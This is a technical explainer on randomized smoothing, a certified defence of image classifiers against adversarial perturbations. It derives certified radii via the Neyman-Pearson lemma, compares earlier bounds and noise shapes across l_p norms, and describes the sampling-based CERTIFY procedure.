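For fixed vote shares, R is proportional to σ, but increasing σ usually lowers p_A. Doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 leaves R at 0.32 if p_A falls from 90% to 74%.

The formula does not contain the dimension d, but a larger image tolerates more noise and so can have a larger certified radius. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's width and height permits twice the σ with exactly the same votes, if f first averages each two-by-two block of pixels, and this doubles the radius. However, the larger image has four times as many coordinates, so changing every coordinate by a given amount also produces an l_2 norm twice as large. The doubled radius therefore allows the same uniform change per coordinate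 as before.

### The worst possible base classifier

The proof is easiest with two classes, A and B. For a perturbation δ, the smoothed classifier returns A at x + δ if f labels more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ as A. But p_A describes only the noisy copies of x. Infinitely many classifiers share the same p_A, and some of them label far fewer noisy copies of x + δ as A than others do.

Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the worst-case classifier, the one that gives A the smallest share of the votes at x + δ among all classifiers that give A a share p_A at x. If A keeps its majority at x + δ under this classifier, it does so under all the others, including the network that the defender uses.

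The region that f labels A must have probability p_A under the Gaussian centred on x. The worst case is the region that meets this condition and has the lowest probability under the shifted Gaussian, centred on x + δ.

To find it, compare the two clouds at each point z. The likelihood ratio is the density of the shifted cloud at z divided by the density of the original cloud there. Both densities are Gaussian with the same σ, so the terms in ‖z − x‖² cancel and leave

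ratio(z) = exp( (δ · (z − x) − ½‖δ‖²) / σ² )

This ratio depends on z only through δ · (z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The ratio equals 1 on the plane halfway between the two centres, is below 1 on the side of x, and grows exponentially on the side of x + δ.

The likelihood ratio at a point is the shifted Gaussian's density divided by the original's, so it measures how much shifted probability A's region gains there per unit of original probability. The worst region reaches the required probability p_A under the original Gaussian while gaining as little as possible under the shifted one, so it consists of the points with the lowest ratios. This region, S, contains all points whose ratio is at most a threshold t, chosen so that S has probability exactly p_A under the original Gaussian.

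No region with probability p_A under the original cloud has a lower probability under the shifted cloud than S. To prove this, take any other region with probability p_A under the original cloud. It leaves out part of S and includes a part outside S, and the two parts have the same probability q under the original cloud. The part left out has ratios of at most t, so its probability under the shifted cloud is at most tq. The part added has ratios above t, so its probability under the shifted cloud is at least tq. Replacing one part with the other therefore cannot lower the region's probability under the shifted cloud.

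This is essentially the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. The lemma concerns how to decide which of two distributions produced a single sample while keeping the rate of false alarms below a set limit. The best rule raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. A two-class f is also a decision rule if the answer B counts as an alarm that the Gaussian has shifted. With p_A = 0.9, its false-alarm rate is 10%. At σ = 0.5, no rule with that rate can detect a shift of length 0.5 more than 39% of the time, so B can get at most 39% of the votes after such a shift.

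The rest is one-dimensional. Since the ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ, S is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. The noise component along δ has standard deviation σ, so S holds a share p_A of the original cloud when its boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The worst possible base classifier is therefore a linear one. Moving the centre of the cloud by δ brings it closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, and the share left for A is

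Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which completes the proof for two classes.

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the decision boundary of the worst-case classifier lies 0.641 from x, and the guaranteed probability of class A under the noise falls as the perturbation grows.

| Length of δ | Smallest possible share for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
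| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.641 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 45% |
| 1.0 | 24% |

A perturbation of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 61% of the votes, so it cannot change the answer. In the worst case, one of length 0.7 could leave A with only 45%, but with a real network A's share may fall by much less.

The proof makes no assumptions about the architecture, weights or training of f, and the lemma even covers an f that answers at random. The proof also applies whether the attacker finds δ with L-BFGS, FGSM, DeepFool, JSMA or Carlini-Wagner, because it uses only the length of δ. Even an attacker who knows the weights, the noise level and the theorem can't change g's answer with a vector shorter than R. Defensive distillation, by contrast, failed against a better attack, in which Carlini and Wagner read the logits directly.

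The method also scales because it ignores the inside of the network. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that exact methods, which always determine whether a harmful perturbation exists, had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Faster methods, which sometimes fail to certify a safe input, assumed particular architectures or needed extensive adaptation to each new one, and none had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

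### More than two classes

With several classes, A doesn't need a majority. It only has to stay ahead of each rival. The lemma already bounds A's share from below, and its mirror image bounds a rival's share from above. A rival with a share p_B gains the most when its region is a half-space on the far side of x, in the direction of δ. After the shift, its share is at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ )

Class A therefore remains the most probable class as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). The factor of one half appears because A's score can fall while the runner-up's rises. The same radius covers the remaining classes because they start with lower probabilities than the runner-up.

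For the picture that f labels "cat" in 80% of noisy copies and "dog" in 15%, R at σ = 0.5 is 0.25 × (0.842 + 1.036), or 0.47. In the worst case, a perturbation of that length ties the two classes at 46% each, and other classes get the remaining votes. Grouping every class except "cat" together would set p_B to 0.2 and reduce the radius to 0.42.

The general formula can also certify a class without a majority, which the two-class version cannot. If A has 40% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, R is 0.26 at σ = 0.5.

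### How fast a vote share can change

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the same radius differently, by bounding how fast a vote share can change as the input moves. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance r changes its output by at most L · r. Every vote share under Gaussian noise is L-Lipschitz for some L.

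A single limit on the slope gives a poor radius, however. Salman and colleagues first prove that a vote share is Lipschitz with constant √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. A class with every vote then has a certified radius of only 0.63σ, although its true radius is infinite. (They add that this bound and the sharper one below give the same radius when the vote is close. That would need a constant of 0.40/σ, which is the steepest slope actually possible and half the value in their lemma.)

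The slope depends on how close the vote is. Let p be A's share at x, let u be a direction of length 1, and let Z be the noise component along u divided by σ, so that Z is a standard normal number. When x moves in the direction u, A's share changes at the rate

(1/σ) · (average of Z over all noisy copies, counting Z as 0 where f does not return A)

As x moves in the direction u, noisy copies ahead of it become more likely and those behind become less likely. For a given share p, the rate at which p increases is greatest when A's region is the set of points furthest in the direction u, which is again a half-space. That rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

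At σ = 0.5, moving the input by 0.1 can change a class's 50% share of the vote by about 8 percentage points. The initial rate of change is at most 3.5 points per 0.1 for a 90% share and about half a point for a 99% share. A nearly unanimous vote is hard to shift because only the thin tail of the noise distribution can lie near the decision boundary.

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale by exactly the amount needed to cancel this variation. Its own slope at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) as x moves is at most

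(φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ) × (1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p))) = 1/σ

On the Φ⁻¹ scale, every class's share is therefore Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. A perturbation δ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most ‖δ‖/σ each. The gap between them cannot close until ‖δ‖ reaches R, where 2‖δ‖/σ equals the original gap.

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) derives the same 1/σ limit directly from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The lemma deals with yes-or-no answers, so the proof replaces a score h(z) between 0 and 1 with a random answer that is 1 with probability h(z) and 0 otherwise. The lemma allows random functions, and this one has the same average over the noise as the score. Levine and colleagues wanted the result for saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a network's answer. Averaging each pixel's importance score over Gaussian noise lets them prove that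 a highly ranked pixel stays near the top under any small perturbation.

The 1/σ limit thus applies to any score between 0 and 1. A defender could average softmax probabilities over the noise instead of counting votes, and the same limit would hold. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the limit to feature encoders, which turn an input into a list of numbers for other models to use and don't return a class.

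*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) uses the result to connect smoothing with another family of certified defences, in which designers build networks whose outputs can't change quickly. Smoothing limits this change by averaging, so f needs no special design and the Lipschitz constant depends only on the noise level. Measuring the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary large network does not work well because, as Cohen and colleagues observe, the known bounds are very loose for expressive networks.

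### Earlier and smaller radii

Researchers had already used votes over noisy copies of an input as a defence, but without a proof. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) gave the first guarantee for such a defence, which they called PixelDP. They described it as the first certified defence that worked with any type of model and scaled to large networks such as Google's Inception network for ImageNet.

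Differential privacy is a standard for releasing statistics about a database. It requires the probability of every possible output to stay nearly the same when one person's record changes, and adding Gaussian noise is a common way to achieve this. In the robustness version, the attacker's perturbation plays the part of the changed record. For any class c and two constants β and γ, the privacy guarantee is

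P(f returns c near x) ≤ e^β · P(f returns c near x + δ) + γ

and the same with x and x + δ swapped. "Near" means after adding the noise. The guarantee holds if σ is at least (‖δ‖/β) · √(2 log(1.25/γ)), with β no greater than 1. Applying it once to A and once to its rival shows that A still wins whenever p_A is greater than e^(2β)p_B + γ(1 + e^β). The certified radius is the largest ‖δ‖ for which some β and γ satisfy both conditions.

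This argument gives a very loose bound because the same β and γ have to cover every possible set of outputs, whereas the Neyman-Pearson lemma deals only with sets that have the observed probability. Also, because β cannot exceed 1, the radius never exceeds 0.57σ, even when the vote is unanimous.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, improved on this with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how different two distributions are, indexed by a number α. For two Gaussian clouds whose centres lie ‖δ‖ apart, the divergence is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Running f on the samples can't make the clouds easier to tell apart, so the two sets of votes differ by no more than that amount. Li and colleagues then calculate the smallest divergence that could put a different class on top:

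−log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = (½(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α))

As long as α‖δ‖²/(2σ²) is below this value for some α above 1, the winner can't change. (When Cohen and colleagues restate the formula, they misprint the outer exponent as 1 − α.)

All these bounds can use the same vote. The table gives their two-class radii at σ = 0.5, along with the radius from the total variation argument, which uses only the overlap of the two Gaussians.

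| Argument | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy (Lecuyer and colleagues) | 0.195 | 0.277 |
| Rényi divergence (Li and colleagues) | 0.516 | 0.954 |
| Total variation | 0.524 | 0.659 |
| Neyman-Pearson (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.641 | 1.163 |

At 90% of the votes, the simple overlap argument gives a slightly larger radius than the one based on Rényi divergence, but a much smaller radius when the vote is nearly unanimous. The Neyman-Pearson radius is more than three times the one from differential privacy in the first column and more than four times in the second. The classifier g is the same throughout, so it already had the additional robustness that the earlier proofs were not sharp enough to establish.

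### Two senses of tightness

R is the largest radius that can be proved without using more information about f. For example, with σ = 0.5, the linear classifier from the proof has vote shares p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1 when its boundary is 0.641 from x. A perturbation of length 0.7 straight towards the boundary changes this classifier's smoothed answer, so a certified radius of 0.7 for these values would be wrong.

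Cohen and colleagues prove that for every perturbation with l_2 norm greater than R, there is a base classifier with the given p_A and p_B for which g's answer changes. Under Gaussian noise, the perturbations that p_A and p_B alone can certify therefore form exactly an l_2 ball. Certifying any perturbation outside that ball takes further measurements of f.

That result shows that for any given perturbation longer than R, some classifier fails on it, but a particular network need not fail just outside R. For any two-class linear f, however, Cohen and colleagues prove that some perturbation only slightly longer than R changes g's answer.

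The two-coordinate classifier used earlier can be used to check the theorem, because its input lies exactly 0.1 from the boundary. At σ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, its vote shares give Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1, so R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = 0.1 each time. The radius computed from the votes alone therefore equals the true distance to the boundary, and the DeepFool perturbation of length 0.102 lies just outside the certified ball.

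### A radius that is much too small

For a nonlinear f, the certified radius can be a tiny fraction of the true one. Cohen and colleagues show this with the classifiers described earlier, where f errs on an interval but g returns the same class everywhere. They can make the certified radius as close to zero as they like by choosing the width of the interval.

Let σ = 1, and let f return B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, the noise lands inside the interval 46% of the time, so A gets 54% of the votes and g returns A. The theorem gives a radius of R = Φ⁻¹(0.54) ≈ 0.1. But B's share of the votes is largest at x = 0, so moving the input in either direction gives A more votes.

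| Input x | Votes for A | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% | 0.10 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 58.8% | 0.22 | infinite |
| 1 | 70.4% | 0.54 | infinite |
| 2 | 92.2% | 1.42 | infinite |

The certificate at x = 0 is small because a linear classifier with its boundary 0.1 away also gives A 54% of the votes, and a perturbation slightly longer than 0.1 changes that classifier's answer. The two classifiers have the same p_A, so the theorem must give them the same radius. A small certified radius may therefore mean only that the vote at x is close, and is not evidence that an adversarial example lies nearby.

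In one dimension, certificates at other points can extend the certified region. The certified interval around 0 reaches almost to 0.1, and the one around 0.1 reaches a little past 0.2. Continuing outwards with overlapping intervals proves that g returns A out to any chosen distance. This approach is infeasible for images, because covering even a small ball in 3,072 dimensions with much smaller balls would take an astronomical number of them.

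## The guarantee in the l_1, l_∞ and l_0 norms

The certified radius R limits the l_2 norm of a perturbation, but many threat models limit a different norm. For example, FGSM fixes the largest change to any coordinate, and JSMA limits how many pixels change. The l_2 theorem also gives guarantees against such attackers, because if every perturbation with l_p norm below r has l_2 norm below R, none of them can change g's prediction. The certified l_p radius is therefore the radius of the largest l_p ball that fits inside the l_2 ball of radius R.

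With two coordinates, the l_2 ball is a disc of radius R. The l_1 ball is a square with its corners on the axes, and the largest one that fits in the disc touches the circle at its corners, where a single coordinate has changed by R. The l_∞ ball is a square with its sides parallel to the axes. At its corners both coordinates have changed by the same amount t, so the corners are t√2 from the centre and the largest square that fits has t = R/√2. With d coordinates, the corners are t√d from the centre, so t can be at most R/√d.

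### Converting the radius

For p between 1 and 2, the l_2 norm of a vector is never larger than its l_p norm. If δ is scaled so that its l_p norm is 1, every entry has an absolute value of at most 1, and the square of that value is no larger than its p-th power. The p-th powers sum to 1, so the squares sum to at most 1. The l_p ball of radius R therefore lies inside the l_2 ball of radius R. No larger l_p ball fits, because a vector with only one nonzero entry has the same l_p and l_2 norms.

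For p above 2, the dimension matters. Among all perturbations with a given l_p norm, the longest in l_2 are those that change every coordinate by the same amount t. Such a perturbation has an l_p norm of t · d^(1/p) and an l_2 norm of t · d^(1/2), so its l_2 norm is d^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. Dividing R by this factor gives

certified l_p radius = R · d^(1/p − 1/2), for p > 2

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine et al., 2020) uses the same formula, which for p = 4 divides R by 7.4 on CIFAR-10 and by 19.7 on ImageNet. As p grows, the divisor approaches √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, so the certified l_∞ radius is R/√d.

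For the two-coordinate linear classifier used earlier, the converted radii are smaller than the true distances to the boundary. The input has R = 0.1, so the certified l_1 radius is 0.1 and the certified l_∞ radius is 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.0707. The true distances are 0.125 in l_1 and 0.0714 in l_∞. The gap arises because the converted radii have to hold for a boundary at any angle.

These formulas are the best possible given only p_A and p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under Gaussian noise, these two values certify exactly an l_2 ball, so the largest l_p ball they can certify is the largest one that fits inside it. In l_∞, the worst case is a linear classifier whose weights all have the same absolute value, which maximizes the combined effect of small changes to many coordinates.

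The l_0 guarantee depends on the limits on pixel values. A coordinate between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1, so changing k coordinates produces an l_2 norm of at most √k. A certificate of radius R therefore covers every such change when k is below R². A radius of 1 or less doesn't cover even one coordinate, and a radius of 2 covers three, enough for one colour pixel. The limit is higher for an image with no extreme values. If every coordinate is 0.5, none can change by more than 0.5, and the limit rises to 4R².

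| Dataset | R | l_1 radius | l_∞ radius in grey levels | Coordinates an attacker may change freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 3 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 8 |

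At R = 1 on ImageNet, the certified l_∞ radius is less than one grey level, so the original is the only image in this l_∞ ball that an ordinary file can store. The l_2 ball contains many others, including every image that differs from the original by one grey level in at most 65,024 of the 150,528 coordinates (about 43%). R would have to exceed 1.52 to cover a change of one grey level in every coordinate.

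The l_∞ limits that have drawn the most attention in computer vision are 8 and 16 grey levels, according to Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. A limit of 8 needs R = 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and R = 12.2 on ImageNet.

For smaller limits the conversion can still be competitive. Blum and colleagues smoothed a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.12, divided each l_2 radius by √d, and certified 62.6% of the test images as correct and stable up to an l_∞ change of 2/255. An earlier smoothed classifier by Salman and colleagues reached 60.8%, and the best of the five other methods in the comparison reached 54.0%. These figures date from early 2020. A change of 2/255 corresponds to R = 0.435, and certifying that radius at σ = 0.12 requires 99.985% of the votes, so little room is left at that noise level.

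### Noise in the shape of the attack

Kumar and colleagues show that uniform noise does much worse than Gaussian noise for l_∞. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other noise distributions might give guarantees for other l_p balls. Uniform noise was the obvious candidate for l_∞ because the factor √d comes from fitting a cube inside a ball, and uniform noise fills a cube around the image by drawing each coordinate independently between −b and b.

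Their argument compares two overlapping cubes. If the attacker moves every coordinate by t, the noise fills a shifted cube with the same side length, 2b. The two cubes overlap by a fraction 1 − t/(2b) of their width in each coordinate, so they share a fraction

(1 − t/(2b))^d

of their volume. At t = 2b/d this is about 37% when d is large. Now suppose that f returns A everywhere in the original cube and B everywhere else. The vote at x is unanimous, but after the shift A gets only 37%. No l_∞ radius of 2b/d or more is therefore certifiable, however large p_A is.

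Uniform noise has standard deviation σ = b/√3, so the limit is about 3.5σ/d. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, that is 0.07 of a grey level. Gaussian noise with the same σ certifies 1.5 grey levels when 90% of the votes agree, about twenty times as much. Uniform noise certifies so little because in high dimensions nearly all of the cube's volume lies close to some face, and a diagonal shift pushes points out through half of the faces at once.

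(Kumar and colleagues also derive a limit of 2b/d for noise spread uniformly over an l_1 ball of radius b, and describe its dependence on d as worse than that of Gaussian noise. But as d grows with b fixed, the noise in each coordinate shrinks too. In terms of the standard deviation per coordinate the limit is about 1.4σ in any dimension, which rules out very little.)

### Why independent noise runs into √d

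A more general theorem by Kumar and colleagues covers any noise whose coordinates are drawn independently from one continuous distribution that is symmetric about zero and has variance σ². It applies to guarantees that use only p_A and p_B and hold for every base classifier. With two classes, the argument has four steps.

1. Take x as the origin and choose a base classifier that looks only at the sum of the coordinates. It returns A if the sum is below a threshold s and B otherwise, with s set so that A gets a share p_A of the votes.

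2. The sum of the d noise terms has variance dσ², so its typical size is σ√d. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean, then gives 1 − p_A ≤ dσ²/(2s²). Rearranged, s is at most σ√d / √(2(1 − p_A)).

3. The attacker adds t to every coordinate. The sum rises by td, and the vote turns against A once td exceeds s. A value of t just above s/d is therefore enough.

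4. This perturbation has an l_p norm of t · d^(1/p). Inserting the limit on s shows that no certified l_p radius can exceed

σ / √(2(1 − p_A)) · d^(1/p − 1/2)

The attacker's changes all point the same way, as in FGSM on a linear classifier, so their sum grows in proportion to d, while the noise terms partly cancel and their sum grows only as √d.

The bound depends on d exactly as the radius that Gaussian noise certifies does. It is 1.7 times the Gaussian radius at p_A = 0.9 and 7.2 times at p_A = 0.999. Most of this gap comes from using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds even for very unusual distributions, rather than from room for better noise. For any fixed noise distribution, the central limit theorem makes the sum nearly Gaussian when d is large. The threshold s is then close to σ√d · Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the bound falls to nearly the Gaussian radius.

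Kumar and colleagues prove a sharper bound for a family of distributions that includes Gaussian noise and Laplace noise (which has a sharp central peak and long tails), with uniform noise as its limiting case. They replace Chebyshev's inequality with a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability of very large sums much more tightly. The new bound is sharper only when p_A is above about 0.99. At p_A = 0.999, it is 3.4 times the Gaussian radius.

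Under either bound, f might still classify images better with another kind of noise, and the larger p_A would then give a larger radius. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, training a new network for each noise shape and each σ. At a given σ, the shape had almost no effect on p_A for the image with the median radius, so changing the shape is unlikely to make up for the decrease in radius as the dimension grows.

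### Noise of any kind

The proof that uses the sum of coordinates needs independent noise. Blum and colleagues drop this requirement. They assume that the noise guarantees an l_p radius r for every base classifier whenever the winning class leads the runner-up by more than some margin m, and from this they derive a minimum variance for the noise.

Shifting the noise by any vector with l_p norm up to r can then change its distribution by at most m in total variation distance. Otherwise, some region's share of the noise would be more than m larger around x than around the shifted point, and Blum and colleagues could use that region to build a classifier whose top class leads by more than m at x but loses its lead after the shift.

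If a distribution on a line barely changes when it is shifted by a length L, it must be wide compared with L. When the line is divided into intervals of length L, the shift moves each interval's probability into the next. Because the total variation between the original and shifted distributions is at most m, the probabilities of any two intervals differ by at most m. Intervals far from the centre hold almost no probability, so no interval can hold more than m. If m is 0.1, the noise must spread over at least ten intervals.

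For p above 2, the l_p ball reaches much further in some directions than in others. Its corners, where every coordinate has moved by the same amount up or down, lie r · d^(1/2 − 1/p) from the centre. With two coordinates, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular directions towards corners. Blum and colleagues show that at least d/2 such perpendicular directions exist in any dimension (in some dimensions, these leave a few coordinates unchanged). The noise has to be wide along every one of them, and Pythagoras's theorem adds up the contributions. The average variance per coordinate must be at least

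(r² · d^(1 − 2/p) / 800) · (1 − m)/m²

For l_∞ this variance grows in proportion to d, so the standard deviation grows as √d. A further argument shows that at least 99% of the coordinates need a variance of this order, so the variance can't be concentrated in a few of them. At p = 2 the power of d is zero, and constant noise per coordinate is enough.

Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an l_p radius of r by smoothing is almost as hard as certifying an l_2 radius of r · d^(1/2 − 1/p), and that dividing R by √d is almost the best way to certify l_∞. The way their bound scales with d supports this, but its constant, 1/800, is very loose. For a change of 8/255 on ImageNet and a margin of 0.5, the bound requires a standard deviation of only 0.61, which is between noise levels that Cohen and colleagues use, whereas Gaussian noise would need σ = 18. The theorem shows that the noise must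 grow with the dimension, but not that images of 224 by 224 pixels are already too large for smoothing.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* the step from large noise to a useless classifier is informal, and Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, call that evidence indirect. They build a minimum of accuracy into their own theorem instead. It covers every smoothing scheme, including those that use a different noise distribution for each input, as long as the scheme meets two conditions:

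- **Robustness.** If a class has at least ½ + s of the votes at x, it keeps at least ½ at every point within l_p distance r of x.
- **Accuracy.** For any two inputs at least 1 apart in the l_p norm, some base classifier has vote shares at those inputs that differ by at least ℓ.

If s is small enough compared with ℓ, then r is at most a constant times min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)). For l_∞ this bound is again proportional to 1/√d. The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions. It uses a classical result from geometry, which implies that for p above 2 every such map distorts some distances by a factor that grows with d. Gaussian noise reaches the limit up to a constant for every p from 1 to infinity. The theorem assumes two classes, but it also applies to the usual certificates for many classes, because they bound the winner's and runner-up's shares separately.

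For l_∞, the accuracy condition that Yang and colleagues call very mild is stricter than it looks. Two images that differ in a single coordinate are 1 apart in l_∞ if that coordinate is black in one and at full brightness in the other. The condition requires that some classifier can still tell them apart after smoothing. A classifier that recognises hummingbirds does not need to do this, since photographs of different things differ in thousands of pixels.

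All three groups assume that the guarantee uses only the vote shares of f, so their bounds may not apply to a method that gathers more information about f.

### Uniform noise is better for l_1

For l_1 the choice of noise does matter, and the best shape tried is the cube, which fails against l_∞ attacks. An l_1 limit of t lets the attacker move one coordinate by t or spread that total over many coordinates. Moving a cube of side 2b by t along one coordinate removes a fraction t/(2b) of its volume from the overlap with the original cube, in any dimension. Spreading the change over more coordinates removes slightly less. The l_1 limit therefore rules out the diagonal shift that breaks the l_∞ guarantee.

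Yang and colleagues give an exact l_1 radius for noise with independent coordinates and a density proportional to e^(−φ), where φ is convex and symmetric. With two classes, the radius is the point below which a single coordinate of the noise falls with probability p_A:

- Gaussian noise: σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)
- Uniform noise: 2√3 · σ · (p_A − ½)
- Laplace noise: −(σ/√2) · log(2(1 − p_A))

The Gaussian radius is the familiar R. Certifying an l_1 radius of σ requires 79% of the votes with uniform noise, 84% with Gaussian noise and 88% with Laplace noise. The order reverses when the vote is nearly unanimous: at 99%, the radii are 1.7σ for uniform noise, 2.3σ for Gaussian and 2.8σ for Laplace. The uniform radius can never exceed √3σ, so certifying a larger one requires raising σ.

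In practice uniform noise performs best. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, at several l_1 radii, using the best σ for each radius. The Gaussian column contains the l_2 results of Cohen and colleagues, which also hold for l_1 because the certified radius is the same in both norms. The Laplace figures are those of Teng and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues used as their baseline.

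| l_1 radius | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 48 | 55 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 40 | 49 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 26 | 42 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 19 | 33 |

The columns may come from experiments that differ in detail, but Yang and colleagues also ran their own comparison and found uniform noise significantly better than both alternatives. On CIFAR-10, it certified 43% of images at an l_1 radius of 2, compared with 16% for Laplace noise.

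Yang and colleagues connect these results to the Wulff crystal, a shape from the physics of crystals that minimises surface energy for a given volume. For each attack norm, they compare densities whose regions of high probability have the same volumes, and prove that a density constant on surfaces of the matching crystal gives the best radius when the vote is close to a tie. The crystal is a ball for l_2 and a cube for l_1. For l_∞ it is a complicated polytope that is hard to sample from, but a ball approximates it well in high dimensions. The best shape therefore generally differs from the shape of the attack set, and round noise such as the Gaussian is a sensible choice against l_∞ attacks as well as l_2 ones. They confirmed on CIFAR-10 that round noise certifies l_∞ changes better than cube-shaped noise does.

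Uniform noise improves the l_1 radius only by a constant factor. Yang and colleagues' limit on the radius is constant for p up to 2, so even the l_1 radius can't grow with the dimension under their accuracy condition. Other researchers have used discrete noise against l_0 attacks. Blum and colleagues credit Lee and colleagues (2019) with showing that it gives l_0 guarantees directly, without deriving them from R².

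### Larger images can take more noise

If σ is fixed, the l_∞ radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d shrinks as d grows. But Cohen and colleagues argue from averaging blocks of pixels that σ can grow in proportion to √d without changing the votes, which keeps the l_∞ guarantee the same at every resolution. R² then grows in proportion to d, so the l_0 guarantee covers the same fraction of the coordinates.

This is compatible with all the lower bounds. Kumar and colleagues limit the radius for a given σ, and Blum and colleagues prove that the noise has to grow as √d, which is the rate the averaging argument allows. Noise this large violates the accuracy condition of Yang and colleagues. At σ = 7, no classifier's vote share could differ by more than 6 percentage points between two images that differ in one coordinate. But a classifier that averages blocks of pixels already gives up such distinctions. This leaves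 the question of whether the noise can grow this fast on real images.

Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 48 by 48 and 64 by 64, and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The three curves of certified accuracy against l_∞ radius were similar, as expected from the argument. But enlarging an image adds no information, so the classification task stays as hard as before.

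Kumar and colleagues instead shrank the images to 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 pixels, kept σ at 0.12, and compared the median radius at each resolution. With the same pictures and classes, the radius was larger at higher resolution, even for p above 2, because the network classified noisy images so much more accurately that the gain outweighed the factor in d.

When they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25, however, the median l_2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet, so the l_∞ radius fell by nearly the full factor of seven that the difference in dimension implies. Kumar and colleagues explain that people use high-resolution images for tasks that they couldn't do well at low resolution. Telling a thousand classes apart takes fine detail, which the noise obscures first.

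Their comparison keeps σ fixed, but the averaging argument implies that the defender should raise it. Restoring the l_∞ radius would take seven times the noise, or σ = 1.75 on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues found that the accuracy of g on ImageNet falls from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.0, so vote shares drop too much for the extra noise to restore the radius. Their certified accuracies support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, 43% of images have an l_2 radius of at least 0.5, which covers 2.3 grey levels in every coordinate. On ImageNet, only 12% have a radius of at least 3.0, which covers 2.0 grey levels. ImageNet's thousand classes account for part of this difference, but they are also the reason for using larger images.

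Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension before smoothing, but leave the idea open. Block averaging an ImageNet photograph down to 56 by 56 pixels, for example, lowers √d from 388 to 97. A change of at most t in every original coordinate changes each average by at most t, so the certified l_∞ radius becomes R/97, where R is the l_2 radius of the smaller image. But the averaging argument shows that smoothing the full photograph with four times the noise can achieve the same result. The defender gains only if f can still recognise the object in the noisy 56 by 56 image.

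## Estimating the radius from samples

The radius formula requires p_A and p_B, but the defender can only estimate them by counting votes on a finite number of noisy copies. A class whose true share is 98% may get 99% of the votes in one sample, and a radius computed from 99% would be too large. Cohen and colleagues handle this sampling error with two procedures. CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, while PREDICT returns only a class and needs far fewer copies. Both can abstain instead of returning an answer. The defender chooses a limit α on the probability of a wrong answer, which Cohen and colleagues mostly set to 0.001.

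### CERTIFY

With the usual sample sizes, CERTIFY works as follows.

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class as a guess at A.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on the class's true share that has at most a probability α of being too high.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

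The bound in step 3 is the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard tool for proportions since 1934. It is the smallest true share p for which the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed is at least α. Smaller values of p are rejected as implausibly low. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, so it holds for any number of samples.

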